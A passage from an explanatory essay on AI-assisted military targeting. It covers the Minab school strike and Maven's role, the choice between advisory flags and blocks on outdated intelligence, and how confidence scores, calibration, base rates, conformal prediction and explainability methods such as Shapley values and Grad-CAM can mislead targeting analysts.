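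Bloomberg's September account focuses more on how people used the software. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, some Central Command personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

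The accounts can be reconciled. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and other people later seem to have assumed that software would catch such errors. If Maven did not check for old data, its users needed to know that. Otherwise, they could take the absence of a flag to mean that the software had checked a target and found nothing wrong.

It would also help to know whether the "target-development platform" in CNN's report was Maven. If it was, the staff were partly right to expect warnings, and commanders ignored the ones they got. If it was another program, someone working only in Maven could have seen no warning and assumed the record was current.

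### An investigation without a published report

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted findings to the command in April. According to Cohen's sources, the command then let only a handful of officers see the interview material, which could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

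The DIA would normally have done its own in-depth review of the imagery and other intelligence after a strike like this, but by early July nobody had ordered one. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said the two could have run together.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg wire story from October, said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. No investigation report had been published by late November, and on 22 November 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site citing The Atlantic, reported that the cause of the strike was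 still officially unexplained.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The White House rejected the finding. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders cannot establish who saw the alerts or what those people knew about the site.

### What changed in Maven afterwards

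A warning about old intelligence can stop an attack like this one only if the contrary evidence is in the targeting record, an operator sees it, and the warning obliges someone to act. In the Minab case, the 2019 note never got into the record. If CNN's sources are right, alerts about the intelligence's age did reach commanders, but evidently did not oblige them to do anything.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to a Bloomberg account relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence underlying a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has also added more open sources on civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises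 a strike.

These changes should make it more likely that contrary evidence turns up and that an operator sees it. In Minab, a comparison with the school's website might have been enough. Some experts have proposed an automatic cross-check against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. But an armed group could list a depot as a school, and a real school might have no listing, so a mismatch gives the analyst a reason to look again but doesn't establish what the building is.

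A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new capabilities had already found some anomalies. Two more useful figures are not public: how many of these anomalies were real errors, and how many errors the software missed.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, an operator may take the building off that day's target list, but another headquarters can select it the next month unless someone at the responsible agency changes the entry. To prevent that, each flag would have to start a correction request, with a named person responsible for answering it.

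Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. This leaves the decision to a human commander, as the department intends, but it also means that a flag can only inform that decision, much as the earlier alerts did. The stricter refresh procedures may go further, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether a commander can waive them.

### An advisory flag or a block

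An advisory flag appears beside the target, and the operator can carry on without responding to it. A block stops the target from moving to the next step until someone has rechecked the intelligence or written down why the strike should go ahead without a recheck. A human decides in both cases, but if everyone is too busy to do anything, only the block takes the target off the strike list.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets have old records, and three of those 300 are now civilian. If the system only shows advisory flags, a commander who approves every target strikes all three. If it blocks strikes on the 300 until an analyst rechecks each one, and each recheck takes an hour, the work takes 300 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 25 analysts. The attack can wait for the rechecks or begin with the other 700 targets. The delay may well be worth it for buildings, since they don't move, though commanders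 would object that the enemy could use the time to empty them. A rocket launcher about to drive away would need a faster procedure.

Connecting the databases sharply reduces the time needed for rechecking. Suppose 20 of the 300 old records also have an analyst's note about a change, and two of the three civilian buildings are among those 20. Blocking only those 20 takes 20 hours of rechecking and catches two of the three errors. The other 280 could keep an advisory flag, but the third error would probably be missed. Choosing which records to block requires a judgement about how much delay to accept to protect a civilian building, and that judgement should be made before the war begins.

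If a recheck had removed the school from the target list, the United States would still have had a real target in Minab, the naval facility next door. Just Security notes that video located by the investigative group Bellingcat showed a Tomahawk hitting that facility the day the school was struck.

Written overrides can become a formality. At five minutes each, 300 overrides take 25 hours, a twelfth of the time needed for the rechecks, so staff under pressure will be tempted to write overrides instead. If a commander may sign one memo for the whole list, the block is again only a flag. Each override should cover one target, state the age of the evidence and the reason for not waiting, and be signed by a named person.

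It also matters who can approve an override. CNN's sources say senior commanders set the alerts aside, so a block that the same commanders could lift might have changed little. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the military is using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A commander working towards that goal has a reason to approve overrides. Someone outside the command, who isn't under pressure to fill the target list, would be a better choice.

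Blocks also need people to clear them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. But he also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for these jobs as early as 2017. Without enough analysts, blocked targets will pile up, and then people will demand exceptions.

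In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would come too late for the first school, but it could protect other buildings with similarly outdated entries.

A block on old records also has to measure a record's age from the last time anyone observed the site, because an old entry can look recent after staff move it to a newer database.

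## Confidence scores: what a percentage beside a suggestion means

The analyst may see a figure such as 87 per cent beside the outlined workshop. The figure is only the score a model gave to the shape of a vehicle in the yard, but she might read it as the chance that the building is military. Even for vehicles, the model may be right about more or fewer than 87 of every 100 that it scores at 87 per cent.

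### How a classifier produces its score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. One might classify the vehicle in the yard as a rocket launcher, a lorry or another vehicle. Its last layer produces a raw number for each class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 0. A formula called softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 63. The launcher gets about 87 per cent, the lorry 12 and the other vehicle just under 2. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building resembles known depots, a similar formula called the sigmoid turns a single logit z into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

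This arithmetic does not take into account how often the model has been right. Softmax would still divide 100 per cent among the same three classes if the picture showed something that belonged to none of them, such as a bread oven on a trailer. Training also tends to push scores up. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training result by raising its scores. They found that larger networks were more overconfident, but do not claim to have proved the cause.

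Even an accurate score would apply only to what the classifier was built to detect. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot establish who is inside.

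### Measuring and repairing calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, a share p of the predictions with that score are correct. To measure how far a model falls short, engineers need images that it did not train on and whose right answers they know. They group the predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that proved correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against the score. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the diagonal mean that the model is overconfident. With 1,000 invented detections, the figures behind the diagram might be:

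| Detections in bin | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 300 | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| 200 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, accₘ is the share correct and confₘ is the average score. In the example, the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 5, or 12 points. An average can be low even when one bin has a large gap, so for high-risk applications, which surely include targeting, Guo and colleagues also use the largest gap in any bin, here 20 points.

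A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. If one building in 100 is military, a model that gives every building a score of 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not help an operator choose between them.

Guo and colleagues found that ECE was typically between 4 and 10 per cent. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes reached 16.5 per cent, while a less accurate five-layer design from 1998 had 4.9 per cent on the same photographs.

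The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits for the vehicle become 2, 1 and 0, and the scores become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Engineers choose T using a separate set of images with known answers. The penalty for each image is minus the logarithm of the score for its correct class, and they pick the T that gives the lowest average penalty. Dividing by this one number reduced the large network's error from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still calls it arguably the most common method, and adds that T is usually above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident.

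Temperature scaling does not change the order of the classes, so a model that mistakes a lorry for a launcher will still label it a launcher, only with a lower score. It also requires knowing the right answers. A careful second look may be enough to identify a tank in a photograph. But it may never become clear whether a building was a militia depot, and engineers may then be tempted to count an analyst's approval as the right answer, in which case the score would predict approval. If the analyst approved everything, a model that gave every building 99 per cent would look almost perfectly calibrated.

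### When conditions differ from the test

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to choose T come from the same distribution as the ones the model will see later. That assumption often fails in war. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US program trained on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test in 2021, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

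The scores stayed high because softmax doesn't account for how unfamiliar an image is. Snow may hide the edges and shadows that distinguished a launcher from a lorry. The network still computes logits from whatever remains, and one logit may be much larger than the others. A temperature chosen on summer images doesn't correct this, and raising it to suit the snow would make the summer scores too low. Engineers could choose a separate temperature for snow if they had enough snowy images with known answers.

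Enemy behaviour is harder to plan for because the enemy has a reason to change it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A force that knows what a detector looks for can also build decoys that get high confidence scores.

Testing under varied conditions shows where confidence scores stop being reliable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) measured calibration on ordinary images, deliberately corrupted photographs and unfamiliar image collections. An army could similarly test its system in snow, at night and in dense towns. Where it has no results, the screen should show a label such as "not tested in snow" instead of a percentage.

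### How many flags are right

A hypothetical town has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. A detector finds 90 per cent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilian ones. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged buildings are military. If engineers reduce the rate of false flags to 1 per cent, the detector wrongly flags 99 buildings, and the military share rises to 90 in 189, or about 48 per cent.

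A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as finding 90 per cent of military buildings and clearing 95 per cent of civilian ones. To judge a building that the software has already flagged, however, the analyst needs the 15 per cent figure instead. The commander should also know that the detector missed ten military buildings, but that does not help anyone judge a particular flag.

The share is low because military buildings are rare. Their frequency, here one in 100, is called the base rate. In a district where 1,000 of 10,000 buildings are military, the same detector produces 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so 67 per cent are right. A share measured in one district can therefore be badly wrong in another, and it also changes if someone moves the score at which the software flags a building. The 90 per cent accuracy that +972's sources gave for Lavender appears to be a share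 of this kind, from a single sample check. It would not have stayed at 90 per cent if the army later added people with lower scores to the list.

Calibrating on the wrong mix of buildings causes the same problem. Engineers often test on sets with many military examples, because they would learn little about military buildings from only a few. If half the buildings in the test set were military, and 87 per cent of those with a score of 87 proved to be military, the score was accurate for that set. A score of 87 raised the odds that a building was military from even to 87 to 13, which multiplied them by about 6.7. In the town, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same increase gives a probability of about 6 per cent. This assumes that military and civilian buildings look the same in both places, which is optimistic.

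Nobody knows the exact base rate for a real town at war, but an army can estimate the share of correct flags directly. Analysts would thoroughly examine a random sample of flags, using evidence the software did not use. If 8 of 50 prove to be military, the estimate is 16 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 8 to 29 per cent. The screen could then show "about 16 in 100 flags of this kind in this district were right", with the number and date of the checks, which is more useful to the analyst than 87 per cent.

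### What is published about Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures for Maven's object recognition come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, the Pentagon data in that report showed that Maven was correct roughly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, with Maven falling below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *NYT* (York, 2024), a short item for the Kyiv Independent, describes the figures as success rates for identifying a tank and gives the low figure as 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere.

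These figures are dated and hard to interpret. It is unclear from these summaries whether 60 per cent is the share of real tanks that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. If it is the first, it does not measure how often Maven mistook other objects for tanks. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an older, higher figure of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. That algorithm worked on video from a single type of drone, so the two numbers do not show that Maven got worse.

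No newer percentage seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The claim may be true, as image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, but NGA gives no figures or test conditions, so an operator can't use it to judge a detection in fog. The agency has also begun to accredit models against formal criteria, with a standard model card, a short document on a model's purpose and performance. It had accredited two models, one of them Maven's, when MeriTalk published *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. If those cards give error rates by terrain and weather, the analyst's screen should show them.

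CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that human analysts remain responsible for validating Maven's labels. It also says the system speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no accuracy figures to support this. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the machine had flagged each item. This is one anecdote, but at that pace he would hardly have noticed whether a score was 60 or 90.

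### Words in place of a number

US intelligence agencies already have a standard way to express likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, ties seven verbal terms to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
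| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

People read words for probability very differently when those words have no fixed numerical ranges. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later found that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

On this scale, a building flagged in the first version of the town example is "very unlikely" to be military. Few people would expect to read that next to a suggested target, which is a good reason to print it. A building flagged by the better detector has a "roughly even chance" of being military. But the words are only as accurate as the number behind them, so an uncalibrated 87 per cent becomes an unjustified "very likely". The same is true when a language model writes the phrase. The ranges also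 lose detail. "Likely" covers both 56 and 79 per cent, which correspond to 44 and 21 errors in 100 flags, so it is better to print the word and the number together.

The directive's other rule may be more valuable for a targeting screen. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and forbids putting both in the same sentence. A single percentage cannot convey both, but the screen could give the likelihood that the vehicle is a launcher on one line and state on another that confidence is low because nobody has tested the detector in snow.

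### Listing every plausible label

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of every label that remains plausible at a chosen error rate. Engineers choose the rate, say 10 per cent, and take a set of images with known answers, say 99. For each image, they subtract the correct label's score from 1, so a low score gives a large result. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold. (To find this position for any set, they add one to the number of images, multiply by the desired success rate and round up.) If the threshold is 0.90, the software lists every label that scores above 10 per cent. For the vehicle in the yard, the list is "rocket launcher, lorry". A clearer picture, with scores of 97, 2 and 1 per cent, would leave only "rocket launcher".

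Over many cases, at least 90 per cent of such lists contain the right label, even if the original scores were poorly calibrated. The guarantee has one condition, exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mix as the 99. Snow and decoys violate this condition, and they also make temperature scaling unreliable.

The guarantee is also an average. Lists could contain the right label 95 per cent of the time in the desert and only 70 per cent in towns, and the overall figure would still be 90 per cent if four-fifths of cases came from the desert. The problem is worse for rare targets. In the town of 10,000 buildings, software that always listed only "civilian" would be right in 99 per cent of cases and miss every military building. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each class, provided they have enough confirmed examples of each.

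There is decent evidence that people make better choices with these lists than with fixed-length lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 paid participants from the general public. Each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

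On all three tasks, people shown conformal lists were more accurate than people shown three labels. The differences were moderate, between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 per cent with conformal lists and 55.4 per cent with three labels. The conformal lists were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and they helped most when they contained only one label. They did not make people consistently faster.

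Other results from the trial are less encouraging for targeting. On two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than the people who had its help; on the emotion task it was right 67.2 per cent of the time. For several kinds of object that the model recognised badly, such as batteries and buckets, people with its lists tended to do worse than people working alone. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn when to distrust the model, whereas an analyst who approves a building as a target may never find out whether she was right.

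The trial also did not compare lists with percentages, because Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's scores from everyone. They mention an earlier study that compared conformal lists with a single prediction, but its experimenters picked the images by hand, partly to highlight cases where the single prediction was wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that there is still no clear account of how conformal lists affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty, and that the best way to use one is "underdefined". In the example of the workshop's yard, the list "rocket launcher, lorry" gives the analyst a reason to look again, but it would be the same whether the lorry had a 12 or a 45 per cent chance. She would also need a calibrated probability to decide how long the second look should take.

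## Showing which features drove the model's score

To decide where to look first, the analyst needs to know which parts of the input the score depended on, which even a calibrated probability doesn't show. Software can divide the score among the inputs, identify changes that would have altered the result, or retrieve similar past cases.

### Dividing a score among three features

A very simple model is enough to show how this works. It uses three yes-or-no features of a building to calculate the log-odds, the raw number that the sigmoid formula turns into a probability:

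log-odds = −4 + 2 (if listed as military) + 1.5 (if walled) + 1 (if heavy vehicles come and go)

One building in the workshop's town is listed and walled but has no heavy traffic. Its log-odds are −4 + 2 + 1.5, or −0.5, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), about 38 per cent.

To divide up that score, the software has to compare the building with something, usually an average of many buildings. In this town 10 per cent of buildings are on the military list, 30 per cent have a wall and 20 per cent have heavy traffic. Those averages give log-odds of −3.15, or about 4 per cent. The attribution for each feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between this building and the average:

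| Feature | This building | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as military | 1 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.9 = +1.8 |
| Walled | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 × 0.7 = +1.05 |
| Heavy vehicle traffic | 0 | 0.2 | 1 × −0.2 = −0.2 |

The three attributions add up to 2.65, the distance from −3.15 to −0.5. They depend on which buildings are used for comparison. In a garrison district where 80 per cent of buildings are on the list, the listing's attribution would be only 2 × 0.2, or +0.4, although the score would still be 38 per cent. A screen that shows attributions should therefore name the group of buildings used for the average.

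These attributions are Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a fair way to divide winnings among the members of a team. The software reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, n is the number of features, S is a set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the average score when only those features are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

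The order makes no difference in the example because the model is a simple sum. It would matter in a model that added 3 only for buildings that are both listed and walled. If we start from a building with neither feature, whichever feature comes second gets the whole 3, so each averages 1.5. Three features have six possible orders, but 20 have more than two quintillion, so programs such as SHAP estimate the average from a sample of them. LIME, another common program, runs the model on many altered copies of the case and fits a simple sum like the one above to the results.

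The listing has the largest attribution, so the analyst knows that it mattered to the score, but she doesn't know whether it is still true. A model like this would have given the same +1.8 for the outdated entry on the Minab school, and the attribution would have been faithful. To check whether a listing is current, she needs a provenance record.

### What would have changed the result

If the software puts every building with a probability above 30 per cent in the analyst's queue, a counterfactual explanation can show her what would have kept this one out. The log-odds fall to −2.5 without the listing and to −2 without the wall, which lowers the probability to about 8 and 12 per cent respectively. Either change would have kept the building out of the queue, but a program that stops at the first answer it finds would show her only one.

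Seeing both helps her decide what to check first. The listing affects the score more, so she should check it before she measures the wall. However, the model has no input for "listed until last year", so the 8 per cent is its score for a building that was never listed. A former depot with an expired entry may be more or less likely than that to be military.

A counterfactual also describes only the model. Removing the wall would lower the score, but it would not change whether the people inside are civilians. Armies also have a reason to keep these explanations secret, since an enemy who read them would learn what to hide.

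### Similar past cases

The analyst may find it easier to judge the building by comparing it with similar ones. With only three features, the software can retrieve every past building that was listed, walled and quiet. If there are 50, and analysts later confirmed 19 of them as military, she can inspect the cases behind the 38 per cent. But if the screen shows only the three most similar confirmed depots, she sees three examples that support the suggestion and none of the 31 buildings that turned out to be civilian.

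With images, the network's inner layers turn each picture into a long list of numbers, and the software fetches the pictures whose lists are closest. These pictures are similar by the network's own measure, so if it relies on the field around a vehicle, the matches will be vehicles parked in similar fields, which an alert analyst might notice. Matches can also be near-duplicates. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, warns that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so five matches could be five views of the same lorry.

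### Heat maps on aerial and radar images

For pictures, feature attribution usually takes the form of a heat map, which colours the areas that counted most. A popular method, Grad-CAM, uses the last pattern-detecting layer of an image network. Each detector there produces a coarse grid of numbers, which are high where its pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a class such as "rocket launcher" would rise if each number in a grid rose slightly, and averages the results to get one weight for that grid. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the picture:

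heat map = max(0, Σ wₚAᵖ), where wₚ = (1/Z) Σ ∂Y/∂Aᵖ

Aᵖ is the grid of detector p, wₚ is its weight, Z is the number of cells in the grid and Y is the score for the class.

The averaging discards differences in how sensitive the score is to each part of the image. For example, a detector might respond equally to two lorries, each covering 5 of the grid's 100 cells, while the score's sensitivity is 0.9 for the first lorry and 0.1 for the second. The grid gets a single weight, 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.05, so both lorries get the same colour from this detector. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) attributes one of Grad-CAM's known failures on overhead images to this averaging. In a scene with five aeroplanes, Grad-CAM marked only one. An analyst could easily conclude that the software had missed the other four.

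Another method covers part of the picture and measures how far the score falls. But when Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the model's score for farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. A network can behave unpredictably when a picture is unlike anything in its training data, such as one with a black rectangle in it. The rectangle also left the rest of the field visible. Partial covering should be less of a problem for a single vehicle, which one patch can hide completely, but it could be just as bad for a large barracks.

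Researchers mostly judge heat maps by eye. Klotz and colleagues cite a review of about 200 publications on explaining models for satellite and aerial images, of which only 16 measured the quality of the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that visual inspection can mislead. In one of their "sanity checks" they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, and in another they trained a network on shuffled labels. Either change should completely alter a map that explains what the network has learned, but some methods produced nearly the same map. Grad-CAM passed, but a sharper-looking variant called Guided Grad-CAM failed. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues note that heat maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. This may be why they convince people, since a map that traces the outline of a tank makes it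 look as if the network has recognised a tank.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast scans, describes a later test in which Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and then retrained the network. Several methods did little better than a random ranking. Other researchers then found that replacing the removed pixels with one fixed colour can also distort this kind of test.

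A good test has to check separately whether the map marks the object and whether the detector needed what the map marked, because a map can do well on one and badly on the other. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of a wildlife detector, tested the first by measuring how many of the map's strongest pixels fell inside the box around the animal, and the second by measuring how often the detector missed the animal once the highlighted area was removed.

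This matters most for radar images, partly because operators can't easily check them. The images are noisy and distorted, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that only experienced viewers can tell subtly different ones apart. MSTAR is a US collection of radar images of military vehicles, and researchers have used it as a benchmark for about three decades. Networks now identify its ten vehicle types about 99 per cent of the time.

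Shaya blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the strip of ground that was left. It identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, the figure was 63.3 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. These networks were trained without the vehicles, so the results show that the background alone is often enough to identify the vehicle, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. Testing a network in new scenes gives a better idea of that. A network that Shaya trained on whole images from two simple scenes got 96.8 per cent right in those scenes but only 22.8 per cent in new, more cluttered ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background was causing some of the errors.

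Heat maps had already revealed this fault. Shaya recounts that in 2018 Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on the surroundings for six of the ten vehicles. *ATRACT* (2026), which describes an experimental system for assessing casualties remotely, reports that Grad-CAM showed a model was partly reacting to the background when it identified arm injuries. In both cases developers compared maps across many images, which an analyst with one picture can't do.

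But a heat map that marks the background is ambiguous, because the map may be wrong or the network may be relying on the background. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with a new method on radar images and finds that Grad-CAM's highlights spread too widely and sometimes fall on the background. The paper suggests that this results from the unusual way radar forms images, and presents the new method's neat coverage of the target as an improvement. Given Shaya's results, the network may sometimes have been using the ground, in which case the new method's map would be misleading.

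An operator also needs to know why the model preferred one label to another. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical submarine crew whose software can't clearly classify a boat as military or civilian. The screen shows a heat map for each label, and the "military" map centres on a harpoon, which leads the crew to realise that the boat is a fishing boat. This is an attractive use of heat maps, but the scenario is invented, and Hensoldt sells military sensors.

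Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, retells a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which software produced two heat maps for a photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other showed the evidence for a flute, but the maps looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would have found it reassuring. Showing the maps for the two leading labels side by side would at least expose the similarity.

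### Credit for features unrelated to the target

Haufe and colleagues describe a problem that remains even when each feature's contribution is calculated exactly. A model may rely on a feature unrelated to what it predicts because that feature helps remove noise from another. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

For example, a thermal camera might measure a roof at 15°C on a night when the air is at 5°C. The model's score is the roof temperature minus the air temperature, and the difference of 10 degrees suggests that people or machines are inside. On an average night the roof is at 17°C and the air at 15°C, so the average score is 2. When the software compares this night with the average, it assigns 15 − 17, or −2, to the roof and −(5 − 15), or +10, to the air. An analyst reading these attributions would think that the cold night was evidence for a military building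 and that the roof temperature counted against it, even though the weather has nothing to do with whether a building is military.

The model is sensible and the attributions add up correctly, but they might lead her to reject a good suggestion. A counterfactual would be no better, because it might show that the same roof would not have been flagged on a 14-degree night, even though a warmer night would also have warmed the roof.

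Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, LIME, counterfactuals and several other methods that can assign importance to such features, though for Shapley values this may depend on how the software fills in the missing information. Common faithfulness tests don't detect the problem, because they remove a feature and check whether the model gets worse, and this model would get worse without the air temperature. Haufe and colleagues also say in passing, without demonstrating it, that explanations by example share these limitations.

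It is unclear how often this happens in real systems. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which found the fault in simulations, describes its practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. The paper recommends testing explanations on realistic artificial data in which the relevant features are known. Developers of targeting systems could run such tests before any analyst sees an attribution. Haufe and colleagues describe newer methods that check how each feature on its own relates to the model's output, and in simple cases these correctly give suppressors no credit. Credit for a feature that stands in for an ethnic or religious group likewise doesn't prove that the model treats that feature as a sign of guilt.

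### Pixels and operators' concepts

Even a faithful heat map only marks places in a picture, but an operator checking an aircraft thinks about wings, engines and tail fins. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, a paper from the research centre of the US arms maker RTX, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues criticise LIME and SHAP for this mismatch. They argue that operators, who are usually experts in their field but not in AI, prefer explanations in terms of concepts they already use.

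Grad-CAM needs access to a network's inner layers, which a supplier may keep secret. The paper therefore proposes using a surrogate, a second model that is open to inspection and learns to reproduce the first one's outputs. For a prototype, the RTX team used a public collection of satellite images with 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft. They took a standard image network, kept most of its layers unchanged, retrained the rest to count engines, and applied Grad-CAM to the result.

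Many of the maps sensibly marked wings, tails and engines. Others marked irrelevant areas, or marked the edge of the picture and hardly any of the aircraft. A version that counted tail fins didn't seem to work at all. The team left out the maps for military aircraft because the collection contained so few of them.

According to the paper, the surrogate learned from the collection's labels rather than another model's answers, so its maps explain a different network that learned the same task. Even a surrogate trained on the original model's answers that agreed with it on 95 of 100 aircraft might reach those answers differently, and the five disagreements could include the case the analyst is worried about. The surrogate is also a neural network, and Grad-CAM still produces coloured pixels, so using a surrogate gets around the original model's secrecy but doesn't provide an explanation in terms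 of concepts.

For those, Stramandinoli and colleagues turn to methods such as TCAV. Someone collects example pictures of a concept, such as swept wings, and the software finds the pattern of network activity they share. It then measures how much strengthening that pattern would raise the score. Operators get an answer in their own terms, but only about concepts for which someone has collected examples. Other programs find recurring patterns automatically, but these may not mean anything to a person. The paper only proposes linking a network's internal patterns to a formal vocabulary of concepts, and it reports no trial with operators.

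### Models that people can read

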